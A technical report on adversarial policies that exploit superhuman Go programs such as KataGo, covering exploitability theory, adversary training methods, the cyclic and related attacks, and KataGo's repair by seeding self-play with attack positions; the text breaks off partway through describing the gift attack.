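# Adversarial training against exploit strategies in game-playing reinforcement learning: how much data it takes and where it stops working

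## Background: self-play, exploits and what a defence must achieve

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Programs that learn games this way usually practise against copies of themselves, and in Go, chess and some other games they now play far better than any human. When someone finds a way of playing that beats such a program, the developer can try to fix it with adversarial training, which means continuing the program's training on games or board positions that contain the losing pattern.

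KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program of its time, needed such a repair. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained solely to beat it. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best human professionals, yet it loses to human amateurs. It wins with the cyclic attack, which draws KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones whose safety KataGo misjudges. KataGo's developer then added positions from the attack to the training data. The opponent's win rate fell sharply, but it recovered after Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further against the repaired KataGo.

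Researchers call the program under attack the *victim*, and an opponent trained only to beat one particular victim an *adversary*. An *exploit* is a way of playing that beats the victim but fails against ordinary competent players. The adversary makes only legal moves. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this threat from tampering with the victim's observations, such as by altering the pixels of its camera image.

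### Policies, best responses and exploitability

A *policy* assigns a probability to each available action in every situation a player can observe. In a *two-player zero-sum game*, whatever one player wins, the other loses. We write $u(\sigma,\pi)$ for the average payoff to a player with policy $\sigma$ against an opponent with policy $\pi$. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a player who wins 97.3% of games and loses the rest has an average payoff of 0.946.

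Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define a *best response* to $\pi$ as the policy that maximises $u(\sigma,\pi)$. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so that neither player gains by changing alone. In two-player zero-sum games every equilibrium gives the same average result, the *value* of the game, $v^*$: what a player can expect when both sides play perfectly. The *exploitability* of a policy is then the best-response value minus the value of the game:

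$$\text{expl}(\pi)=\max_{\sigma}u(\sigma,\pi)-v^*$$

Exploitability is zero for an equilibrium policy and positive for any other policy. When the two sides of a game differ, as Black and White do in Go, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages it over both sides.

The maximum in that formula ranges over every possible policy. Computing it exactly means working through the whole tree of possible games, and Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. What researchers can do is freeze the victim. The game then becomes a single-player problem, with the victim as part of the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a good response. Suppose the search produces an adversary $\hat\sigma$. Since $\hat\sigma$ is only one of the policies in the maximum,

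$$u(\hat\sigma,\pi)-v^*\le\text{expl}(\pi)$$

A trained adversary gives a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is, so failing to train one does not show that the victim is hard to exploit. The bound can be close to the true value. In Leduc poker, which is small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly, the neural-network adversaries of Timbers and colleagues recovered 86% of the true figure against a random player and 93% against a trained one. In chess, the same method beat an agent trained on 50,000 batches of data but found no exploit against agents trained on 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the adversary had nothing to learn from because it never won a game. If they are right, we can infer very little from the negative result about how exploitable the stronger agents were.

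Exact exploitability is of limited use in chess or Go, because a strong program that loses to one very clever line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much training an adversary needs to find the exploit, which this report later uses as a measure of robustness.

*Self-play* is training against copies of oneself. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe it as a loop that takes the current policy $\pi_t$, finds a policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that beats it, and repeats with $\pi_{t+1}$ as the new opponent. The loop makes steady progress if the game is *transitive*, meaning that each policy has a rating $f$ and the outcome depends on the difference in ratings, $u(\sigma,\pi)=f(\sigma)-f(\pi)$. A policy that beats its predecessor then beats everything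 the predecessor could beat. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between trained agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which wins against some opponents are offset by losses against others. Where the cyclic part matters, each new policy can beat the previous one without being better overall.

Many researchers expected little non-transitivity in high-level Go. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and others that real-world games become more transitive as skill rises. But Wang and colleagues found a cycle at the top level of play: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and most amateurs beat the adversary.

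### Two training objectives

The cheaper form of adversarial training works with adversaries that already exist. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the victim's policy with network weights $\theta$, let $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$ be the adversaries, and let $\lambda$ be the share of training games against them. The rest is self-play against a copy of the current weights, $\bar\theta$. Training then aims at

$$\max_\theta\;(1-\lambda)\,u(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\bar\theta})+\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}u(\pi_\theta,\alpha_k)$$

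Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested defences on KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one of them, 18% of the games were against a frozen adversary and 82% were self-play.

The ordinary games are meant to preserve the victim's general strength. Gleave and colleagues compared training with and without them in a simulated contest in which one humanoid robot tries to run past another. Training the runner against the adversary alone cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against a normal opponent. A runner that met the adversary or a normal opponent at random in each episode kept most of its skill, though the normal opponent's win rate against it rose from 48% before this training to 57% after it.

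The more ambitious objective drops the list of adversaries and asks for the best result against the worst possible opponent:

$$\max_\theta\min_\sigma u(\pi_\theta,\sigma)$$

In a zero-sum game this amounts to minimising exploitability. *ApproxED* (2023) does so directly in continuous games, using learned best-response functions in place of the exact minimum. It notes that earlier methods for finding equilibria tend to cycle or diverge. In a game like Go, nobody can compute the best response that gives the inner minimum. A developer can use a freshly trained adversary instead, but must train a new one every time the victim changes. A fixed set of adversaries only has to be trained once, but the objective then doesn't cover how the victim plays against opponents outside the set.

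### A repair that moves the weakness

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the easier objective can fail completely. If a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the value of the game is 0, and the equilibrium policy plays each hand with probability 1/3.

The best response to a victim that always plays rock is always-paper, which earns 1 per game, so the victim's exploitability is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible. Training the victim against paper alone ($\lambda=1$, $K=1$) turns it into always-scissors, because a policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$ earns $s-r$ against paper, which is largest at $s=1$. The victim now beats its old adversary every time, but always-rock earns 1 per game against it, so its exploitability is still 1.

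Adding self-play does not help much. If the victim starts again from always-rock with $\lambda=0.18$, 82% of the training opponents play rock and 18% play paper. Rock earns −0.18 on average, paper 0.82 and scissors −0.64, so the victim switches to paper. Now every opponent plays paper, and the victim switches to scissors. Against 82% scissors and 18% paper, rock does best, earning 0.64 on average, so the victim returns to rock.

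A learner that takes smaller steps might settle down, but only at a policy that leaves the whole mixture of training opponents evenly balanced. That policy plays rock and scissors 40.65% of the time each and paper 18.7%. The victim plays too little paper to compensate for the excess paper in training, so always-rock scores an average of about 0.22 per game against it (in general $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, for $\lambda$ up to a third). The min-max objective avoids this distortion and selects each move one third of the time, with exploitability 0. However, a policy that is hard to exploit isn't necessarily good at exploiting others. Timbers and colleagues mention that this one only ties with always-rock, which is trivial to beat.

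Unlike rock-paper-scissors, where every pure choice of hand loses to another, Go is a game of *perfect information*, in which both players see everything, and a single policy without any randomness could in principle be perfect. Fixing one weakness in a Go program therefore need not create another. Tseng and colleagues expect Go to be a favourable case partly because it has no built-in trade-off between ordinary strength and robustness. The training signal is still narrow, as it is in rock-paper-scissors, because practice against one adversary corrects the victim's play in the positions that adversary leads to.

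### Go, and how KataGo chooses a move

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes its stones off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe as long as its owner leaves them open, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. When two groups without such points surround each other, the fight often depends on which runs out of liberties first.

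A player may also *pass*. Two passes in a row end the game. Each side scores one point for each of its stones and each empty point they surround, and the side with more points wins. White typically receives 7.5 extra points for moving second. Human players agree on which stones are hopeless and remove them before counting. The computer rules in the KataGo experiments score the board automatically, so a player who passes too early can lose a game that a human referee would have scored as a win. Most rule sets also contain a *superko* rule, which prevents endless loops by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier board position.

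KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for chess, shogi and Go. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes the procedure. A neural network reads the position and produces two main outputs. The *policy head* gives a probability for each possible next move, and the *value head* estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each pass through the tree starts at the top and at every step goes to the child position $c$ with the highest score

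$$V(c)+1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'}N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined so far below $c$, $P(c)$ is the policy head's probability for the move, and $N(c)$ is the number of earlier passes through $c$. The first term favours moves that have led to high-value positions. The second favours moves with a high $P(c)$ and few earlier passes, and it shrinks as passes accumulate. When the search reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position and includes the network's evaluation of it in the averages for the positions leading to it. When the search ends, KataGo picks a move largely by how many passes went through each one.

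The number of *visits* is the number of positions KataGo examines before a move. With one visit, it plays directly from the policy head, and it plays better with more. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits in their evaluation. The 97.3% result above is for 4,096 visits.

Search cannot reliably correct the network's errors, because the network guides the search and supplies its evaluations. Timbers and colleagues documented such a failure in their own copy of AlphaZero. Near the end of some Go games, its policy head gave passing a very low probability, so the search barely examined that move until the last moment. When it did, the value head rated the pass a certain win, although passing lost the game. In one case, further search lowered the estimate to 0.23, but by then the pass had received so many visits that the program still chose it.

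Self-play supplies the training data for both heads. The policy head learns to predict the distribution of passes that the search produced, and the value head learns to predict who won. With $p$ for the search's distribution over moves $m$, $z$ for the actual result $r$, and hats for the network's predictions, the basic loss is

$$L=-1.5\sum_{r}z(r)\log\hat z(r)-\sum_{m}p(m)\log\hat p(m)+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

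where the last term keeps the weights small. Wu's original run produced 4.2 million games in 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, and later networks trained for far longer. Still, if two copies of KataGo never steer a game into a certain kind of position, the value head receives no correction for misjudging it. Adversarial training changes which games feed the loss and leaves the loss itself as it is.

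### What counts as a robust program

No one expects perfect play from a Go program, so some exploit always exists in principle. A defence needs a more modest target than removing every exploit, for which Tseng and colleagues propose three measures.

*Human robustness* means not making blunders that a person would avoid. A program is human-robust if an all-knowing observer could find no point at which a human of ordinary skill, taking over some of its decisions without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. In Go, this rules out losing a game that an ordinary player could have rescued by taking over for a few moves. None of the defended programs in the study is human-robust. Against the cyclic attacks, a human would capture the adversary's weak stones inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring.

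*Training-compute robustness* is the price of an attack. At level $p$ it is the smallest amount of computing that suffices to train an adversary that beats the victim in at least a fraction $1-p$ of games, while using no more computing per move than the victim does:

$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{\sigma}\{C(\sigma):\Pr(\sigma\text{ beats }\pi)\ge 1-p\}$$

with $C(\sigma)$ for the cost of training $\sigma$. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on $R_p$, and a cheaper one may remain undiscovered. There is also a trivial bound. Retraining the victim from scratch yields an opponent that wins half the games, so $R_{0.5}$ can never exceed the cost of the victim's own training. The original cyclic adversary cost 2,223 GPU-days, a GPU-day being one day of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of KataGo's training cost. On the higher estimate of that cost by Tseng and colleagues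 it is 10%.

*Inference-compute robustness* is the rate at which the victim's win rate rises as it uses more compute per move, measured against the adversary for which the rise is slowest. The baseline for comparison is the victim playing a copy of itself whose search budget stays constant. The undefended KataGo does poorly on this measure. Increasing its search from 4,096 visits to 10 million reduced the adversary's win rate from 97% to 72%, though the second figure comes from only 50 games. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

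All of these measures depend on which adversary the repaired victim faces. A *fixed attack* uses the same adversary as before the repair, while a *retrained attack* uses one trained further, or from scratch, against the repaired victim. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo's adversarial training reduced the original cyclic adversary's win rate to 0%, but that retraining the adversary brought it back to 92% with only a slight change of strategy. In Gleave and colleagues' work on robot runners, new adversaries beat the repaired runners at least as often as the old adversary had beaten the original. Success against a fixed attack shows that the victim has learned to handle one opponent, but it must also withstand retrained attacks to count as robust. Such a test needs a stated limit on the attacker's computing, since an attacker with unlimited computing could simply train a better Go program.

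## How an exploit is found: training an adversary against a fixed victim

Wang and colleagues found weaknesses in KataGo with a modified version of its training program. Their adversary starts as a neural network with random weights and plays only against a frozen copy of KataGo.

The attacker needs *gray-box access*, meaning they can feed any position to the victim's network and read the outputs, but they don't need direct access to its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program, whether open-source or commercial, has this access. The attack also assumes that the victim doesn't change, which is normal for a program whose training has finished.

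An adversary with enough compute could win by playing better Go, so a high win rate alone does not show that it has found a specific weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore also track how much compute the adversary uses in training and in play, and check whether it loses to players whom the victim beats.

### Training on the adversary's moves

In self-play, the moves of both sides become training data. Wang and colleagues instead use *victim-play*, in which the adversary plays against a frozen victim, KataGo, and trains only on its own turns. If it also trained on the victim's turns, its policy head would learn to imitate KataGo.

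The adversary chooses its moves by tree search, as KataGo does, and the search must predict the opponent's replies. Self-play search predicts them with the player's own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of the player but can miss the best moves against a different opponent. Suppose a trap wins if the victim replies at point A and loses if it replies at point B, and the victim's policy head chooses A 90% of the time. A search that predicts B values the trap at close to zero, while one that uses the victim's network to predict replies values it at about 0.9, so the adversary sets the trap.

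*Adversarial MCTS* works in this second way (MCTS, or Monte Carlo tree search, is the general name for KataGo's kind of search). When the search reaches a position $x$ where the victim is to move, it draws the next position at random from the victim's policy head, $c\sim\pi^v(x)$. Where the adversary is to move, it goes to the child position $c$ with the highest

$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

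This is close to KataGo's rule. $P(c)$ now comes from the adversary's policy head, and $\alpha$ sets how much the search explores. $S(x)$ counts the positions at or below $x$ in the tree where the adversary is to move or the game is over, and $\bar V(c)$ is the average evaluation of such positions at or below $c$. Unfinished positions with the victim to move are excluded from both, and the adversary's network has not trained on them.

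Sampling from the policy head takes little compute, but it models the victim as a player that doesn't search, so it underestimates a victim that does. A more accurate version, A-MCTS-R, runs a separate search for the victim at every predicted reply. This multiplies the adversary's compute by the victim's number of visits. An adversary using 600 visits against a victim using 4,096 would need about 2.5 million visits per move. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with the sampling version, A-MCTS-S, and used A-MCTS-R to study what better predictions would add.

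Even a rough simulation of the victim's search can help. A Go expert on the team examined five positions in which the adversary had a winning advantage over KataGo at one million visits but then made a losing move. Simulating 10 victim visits per reply corrected the adversary's move in two of the positions, and simulating 100,000 corrected it in all five. Giving the adversary more visits of its own did not help in the same way. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600, which suggests that its strategy depends little on looking further ahead.

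### A curriculum of stronger victims

A network with random weights loses almost every game against a strong Go program, so it can learn very little from the results. Wang and colleagues addressed this in two ways. The adversary uses KataGo's network design, which has extra outputs, such as a prediction of which player will own each point, that let it learn about Go even from games it loses. It also trains on a *curriculum* that starts with weak victims and moves to stronger ones when its win rate passes a threshold.

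The curriculum first makes the victim stronger by switching to successively later KataGo networks, which KataGo's developers have released from its entire training history. Once the adversary beats the strongest network playing without search, the curriculum increases that network's visits. The longest run had 28 stages. It began with a small early network, moved through ten later ones, all without search, and then roughly doubled the final network's visits at each stage, from 2 to 131,072. The win rate needed to advance was 50% at first and 75% in the later stages.

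The adversary's network stayed small throughout. It evaluates a position with about 1/48 of the computation that the strongest KataGo network in the curriculum needs, although the adversary's search also runs the victim's network to predict replies.

### The pass attack and the first repair

Wang and colleagues' first adversary took only about 20 GPU-days to train and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which they estimate plays at the level of a weak professional. The adversary secures one corner and leaves KataGo most of the board, but scatters a few stones through KataGo's area. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the computer scoring rules, the adversary scores its corner, but the stray stones keep KataGo from scoring much of the space around them.

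In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the other three. After its last move, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, KataGo predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

Wang and colleagues think KataGo's network misjudged the positions because they were too different from those it saw in self-play. Some people speculated instead that KataGo was following human conventions, under which both players would agree to remove the stray stones. Wang and colleagues reject this because they had disabled the settings that make KataGo behave more like a human, and because the scoring rules they used were at least as common in its training as any other set.

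A little search by KataGo weakens this attack. The adversary's win rate fell from 100% to about 15% when KataGo used 8 visits. With A-MCTS-R, the adversary still won 88% of games against 8 visits, but only 8% against 16.

Wang and colleagues repaired the weakness with a hard-coded rule rather than more training. The patched KataGo may pass only when it has no legal moves left outside the territory enclosed by *pass-alive* groups. A group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed on every turn. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch had little effect on ordinary strength. Against the original, the patched program won 456 of 1,000 games with no search on either side and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits.

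But the rule created a new weakness. In a *seki*, two opposing groups share a space where whoever plays first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points. The patched program, unable to pass, would have to play into the seki and lose by 25.5. Wang and colleagues found this weakness when they trained an adversary starting from an early KataGo network instead of random weights. The adversary beat the patched program by repeatedly setting up seki positions, but lost to the original.

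### Repeating the attack

The main follow-up experiment applied the same attack to the patched KataGo, again training the adversary from random weights. Wang and colleagues examined games from different points in the training. Early on, the adversary had no consistent strategy that a human could recognise. After about 220 million training steps, it regularly beat the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, by drawing it into building one large group with few liberties. The adversary surrounded this group with single stones that KataGo could have captured, but KataGo often connected its stones by filling one of the group's last two liberties, and the adversary then captured the whole group. This early method won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

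From about 270 million training steps on, the adversary mostly used the cyclic attack. Until nearly 500 million steps, it still struggled against a victim that used search, probably because the captures came too soon after the victim's decisive mistake. A searching victim can see a capture one or two moves away. Later versions of the adversary set up captures that took more moves to complete.

The finished adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The cyclic attack also won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits against the original KataGo, which lacks the patch's passing rule. It therefore does not depend on the patch, whereas the seki adversary's attack depended on it entirely.

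### A cyclic game, move by move

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, summarises the attack in three steps: the adversary forms an inside group, the victim surrounds it, and the adversary then surrounds the victim. Wang and colleagues trace these steps in a game in which the adversary played White against the patched KataGo at 1,600 visits.

The adversary played poor, unusual moves from the start. By move 9, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90%, and a strong human in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage.

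On move 20, the adversary began building a small group in one quarter of the board. The group looked dead by normal standards. The adversary usually plays its other stones near the edge, on the second and third lines, and lets KataGo dominate the centre. The Go expert who analysed the game suspects that this makes the later encirclement easier, because KataGo often doesn't respond to moves in areas where it is already strong.

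On move 74, the adversary started using the apparently dead stones to surround KataGo's stones in the top left. This took more than 100 moves. Meanwhile, KataGo's stones formed an isolated group that looped around and connected to itself.

Just before move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and would then have won by a huge margin. The expert judged that even someone with only a few months of Go experience might have found a saving move. After move 189, KataGo could no longer save the ring, and it had no way to recover in the 109 moves that followed.

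In a typical loss to this adversary, KataGo's predicted chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, then drops suddenly, often one move before the capture. In some games the prediction swings back and forth before settling on a loss. The adversary's predictions change much more slowly and are less confident.

The adversary does not execute the plan perfectly. The expert examined ten games it lost, and in all of them it had built a ring or come within one stone of doing so. In four, it could have captured the ring but let KataGo save it, in some cases because its search predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo were playing without search. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement. KataGo may not have detected the danger in those games, since most of the moves it used were also natural ways to finish a game from far ahead.

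### Why this is not simply strong play

A member of the research team who was a Go novice beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. In all these games its search modelled the human opponent as KataGo, which may have made it somewhat weaker. The researchers doubt that a more accurate model of its opponents would have helped much, because the adversary's success against one version of KataGo often doesn't carry over even to another version.

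Odd moves alone are not enough to beat KataGo with search either. The team tried scripted strategies, such as playing at random along the edge or mirroring the opponent's moves. The edge strategy won 45% of its games as White against the original KataGo without search. None of the scripts worked well once KataGo used at least 4 visits, and they almost never beat the patched version. The adversary had to learn a particular sequence of steps to beat KataGo with search.

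Wang and colleagues tested whether other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both running at settings the team considers superhuman. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary's search also still predicted KataGo's replies, which often differed from the moves these programs played.

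Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, did much better using the same idea. He studied the adversary's game records and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each.

Pelrine then gave the KGS bot *handicap stones*, extra stones that a weaker player places on the board before the game begins. He won with handicaps of three, five and nine stones. With nine, a human professional would be virtually certain to beat any opponent. The handicap made the first step harder, because the bot's stones surrounded his inside group from the beginning. At move 141, his encirclement still had several gaps that the bot could have used to save itself, but it didn't, and it resigned at move 227.

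Other players have since repeated the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. These results and Pelrine's wins make it likely that the programs share the underlying weakness, and that the adversary transferred poorly because it had specialised in steering KataGo. An attacker also needs less access, because they can find an exploit by training against an open program and then use it by hand against a closed one.

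### The parallel attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues developed a similar method at DeepMind, called ISMCTS-BR, and applied it to their own replica of AlphaZero. Their adversary also trains against a frozen opponent and predicts its replies during tree search. Like the sampling version of Adversarial MCTS, it predicts AlphaZero's replies from the policy head alone, even though AlphaZero used 800 search simulations per move in the actual games. ISMCTS-BR also works in games with hidden information, such as poker. Before each pass through the tree, it samples the opponent's hidden cards according to how likely the opponent would have been to play as it did with each possible hand. Go has no hidden information, so it doesn't need this step.

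Timbers and colleagues attacked two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how the value head learned. One learned from the final results of games, and the other from a target based on value estimates 25 steps later. The first version won only 23.25% of games against the second but was harder to exploit. The adversary beat it in about 20% of games, compared with about 40% for the second version. They conclude that choosing between programs by head-to-head results can favour the one with poorer worst-case performance.

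Those percentages are only lower bounds, and they depended heavily on how the adversary trained. When the team added a curriculum that raised AlphaZero's search from 1 simulation to 800 in seven stages, the adversary reached win rates of around 90%. Wang and colleagues interpret the same results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 simulations. Either way, the first experiment greatly underestimated how exploitable the programs were, so its ranking of the two may not be reliable.

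The attack on KataGo is stronger evidence that superhuman programs are exploitable than the attack on DeepMind's AlphaZero replica. Nobody has tested the replica against humans, and Wang and colleagues' indirect estimates of its strength range from the level of a top-300 human player to slightly above the best. The replica is also private, whereas anyone can download KataGo and check the result. Wang's team also patched the first weakness and attacked again. Without the second run, they would have found only the pass attack, which fails against even modest search.

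Poker experiments by Timbers and colleagues give another reason not to rely on a single automated search for exploits. Their adversary won 1.259 big blinds (the standard forced bet) per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong poker program. An older method designed specifically for poker had won 4.020 big blinds per hand against the original Slumbot, but only after its designers restricted it to checking or calling in the first two betting rounds.

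## Starting self-play games from positions that contain the exploit

In mid-December 2022, David Wu, KataGo's creator and main developer, changed its official training run so that about 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. Online Go players then found other ways of arranging the ring, Wu added positions from these too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

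This defence changes where some training games begin, but not who plays them or what the network learns from them. If $s_0$ is the normal start of a game and $D$ is the collection of seeded positions, each game starts from

$$s=\begin{cases}s_0 & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon\\ \text{a position from } D & \text{with probability } \varepsilon\end{cases}$$

with $\varepsilon=0.0008$ at first. KataGo then plays both sides to the end. Wu kept the share small to protect KataGo's strength in normal games.

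Wu had used the technique before. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a thread on the Online Go Server's forum, one contributor explains that Wu's seeded positions usually came from professional games in which a human had found a better move than KataGo. Another says such positions improved how KataGo reads broken ladders. (A ladder is a long diagonal chase, and a broken one lets the chased stones escape.) Wu also added a large collection of variations of Mi Yuting's flying dagger, an extremely complicated opening that KataGo had misplayed. These repairs dealt with positions that arise in normal games, where no opponent was searching for a nearby variant that KataGo still misplayed.

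### Why a seeded game is an efficient lesson

Training against the adversary itself would also expose KataGo to cyclic positions, but Tseng and colleagues consider this less sample-efficient. Much of each game has little to do with the weakness. In the game from the previous section, more than 100 moves passed between the start of the encirclement and KataGo's last chance to save the ring. A seeded game can start close to the critical moves.

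A self-play game also yields about twice as many policy training examples as a game against an adversary, because KataGo's policy head trains on both sides' moves in self-play but only on KataGo's own moves against an adversary. The developer doesn't have to run the adversary during training, or even have one, as long as someone can supply the positions.

However, the value head learns from game results, and in a seeded game both players have the same blind spot. If neither finds the moves that capture the ring, the ring survives and the result reinforces the wrong evaluation. Learning therefore has to start with positions in which the capture is close enough for the search to find, then work backwards to earlier positions.

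A long reply in the forum thread, evidently by Wu, describes such a progression for a ring with a larger enclosed space attached to it. To capture this ring, the attacker must play a particular move, keep filling the ring's liberties, and play back into the middle of a three-point space after losing three stones there. The networks first had to learn the later steps and to judge the ring as capturable throughout them. Only then could training teach them the first move. About 22 networks after the seeding began, the newest network had just begun to learn it.

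According to the same reply, one network's search took roughly 5,000 visits to discover the starting move, and the next network's took about 500. Both searches rated the move highly after trying it a few times, but most of the visits passed before they tried it at all, because the policy head gave it such a low probability. The contributor added that if several consecutive moves have this problem, even 10 million visits might not be enough. Earlier in the thread, another contributor reported that the policy head's probability for the correct move in a cyclic position had risen from 2% to 7.8% over three successive networks. That is still low, but a search would try the move far sooner.

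### What the developer has to know

Wu chose the first positions by hand from games the cyclic adversary had played during its training and evaluation. The work took several hours, according to his description, which Wang and colleagues quote. He added contrasting examples, "where you would have the same group with different numbers of liberties", and others in which the eyes differed.

An *eye* is an empty point that a group encloses. It is *false* if the opponent can threaten to cut off some of the stones around it and force the owner to fill it in. In a ring, an eye that looks false can be real, because stones that seem cut off are still connected through the rest of the ring. Without examples of rings that survive, a network might make another serious error and learn to treat every ring as certain to be captured.

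The method therefore needs someone who knows that the exploit exists, can tell living rings from dead ones, and understands which small changes to a position switch a ring from one to the other. Wu met these conditions, partly because Wang's team had given him its game records. Contributors to the forum thread noted that he was looking for something better than adding blind-spot positions by hand. A hand-made collection can only cover variants that someone has already found or thought of.

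The repair also does not change networks that people have already downloaded. One contributor to the thread was still using a small KataGo network from February 2020, and another user was told in reply to a question that all the networks of that size predated any training on blind spots.

### The May 2023 network

The original adversary won all 50 games against the last network trained before the seeding began, which played at 200 visits. Against a network released in May 2023, after five months of seeded training, it won 0 of 50 games at 32 visits and 0 of 400 at 1,600 visits. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the research team's website, reports that the May network beat the adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) even without search.

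KataGo's training run produces networks of several designs from one shared pool of games. Wang and colleagues tested three of these designs against the original adversary. All three improved gradually, over several hundred million training steps, and at about the same rate for a given amount of training data. This suggests that the improvement came from the data and did not depend on the details of one network.

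The team then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. They started with a slightly older 60-block network (blocks measure a network's depth) and raised its visits in stages from 32 to 1,600. They then switched to the May 2023 network and raised its visits from 32 to 2,048. The fine-tuned adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May network at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but the ring was now in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

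Wang and colleagues stopped this run because of a conference deadline, while the win rate was still rising, so the attack could have reached more than 47%. The extra training, about 1,155 GPU-days, made the adversary more specialised. Its win rate against the June 2022 network it had originally learned to beat dropped from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 55.8%. It won 12.75% of 400 games against an 18-block network from 2023, playing at 4,096 visits, that it had never trained against.

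A small change in the ring's location and surroundings was therefore enough to make the attack work again. Five months of seeded games had trained KataGo to beat the original adversary every time with modest search, but not to evaluate rings correctly in general.

### The December 2023 network

By December 2023, KataGo had been training on seeded games for a year, and the amount of this training had more than doubled since May. Its strongest network now used the 18-block design, which plays better than the older designs with the same amount of compute. Tseng and colleagues attacked this network in two ways, one of which was to continue training the adversary that had beaten the May network.

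The *continuous adversary* is named for its training, in which newer KataGo networks replaced its victim as they came out. It started against a network from August 2023 at 1 visit and worked up to later networks at 512 visits. It won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits, although it had trained almost entirely against victims with 512 visits or fewer.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, describes one of the adversary's wins. By about move 65 the adversary had outlined a sizeable group in the centre, and by move 98 KataGo had loosely surrounded it. On move 122 the adversary completed the inside of its group with a *double cut*, an arrangement of stones that appears in nearly all its games. KataGo then closed its ring of stones around the group, and the adversary surrounded the ring. KataGo missed its last chance to connect the ring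 to safety on move 210, and the adversary captured it seven moves later.

Pelrine also learned this attack and used it to beat the December network at 512 visits, but only after more than 20 attempts. In several failed games he set up the attack correctly, but KataGo saved itself at the end. He succeeded when he disguised the final threat with a move that threatened to cut off a valuable tail of stones while also taking liberties from the ring. KataGo gave up the tail and then had one move to save the ring by capturing part of the inside group, but it played elsewhere.

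The team's explanation is that the last threat must not look like a threat to the ring. Pelrine had won his earlier games far more easily, which also suggests that KataGo had learned something useful from the seeded games.

### The gift attack

For the other attack, Tseng and colleagues started from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had settled on cyclic play, hoping this would encourage it to explore. The run nearly failed because the adversary learned to prolong games with *ko* fights, in which the two players keep recapturing single stones. Training games on a full-size board stopped after 900 moves, and the program scored the position at that point, even if the adversary would have lost the finished game.

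The team began counting games that reached the limit as losses, and the share of such games fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero when they made the penalty larger than the one for the heaviest possible defeat. The adversary then found an exploit that doesn't involve rings, and won 91% of its games against the December network at 512 visits.

In the *gift attack*, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The position contains three neighbouring points in a row, A, B and C, inside the adversary's area. KataGo has a stone on B, and A and C are empty.

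1. KataGo plays on A. It now has two connected stones, and their only liberty is C.
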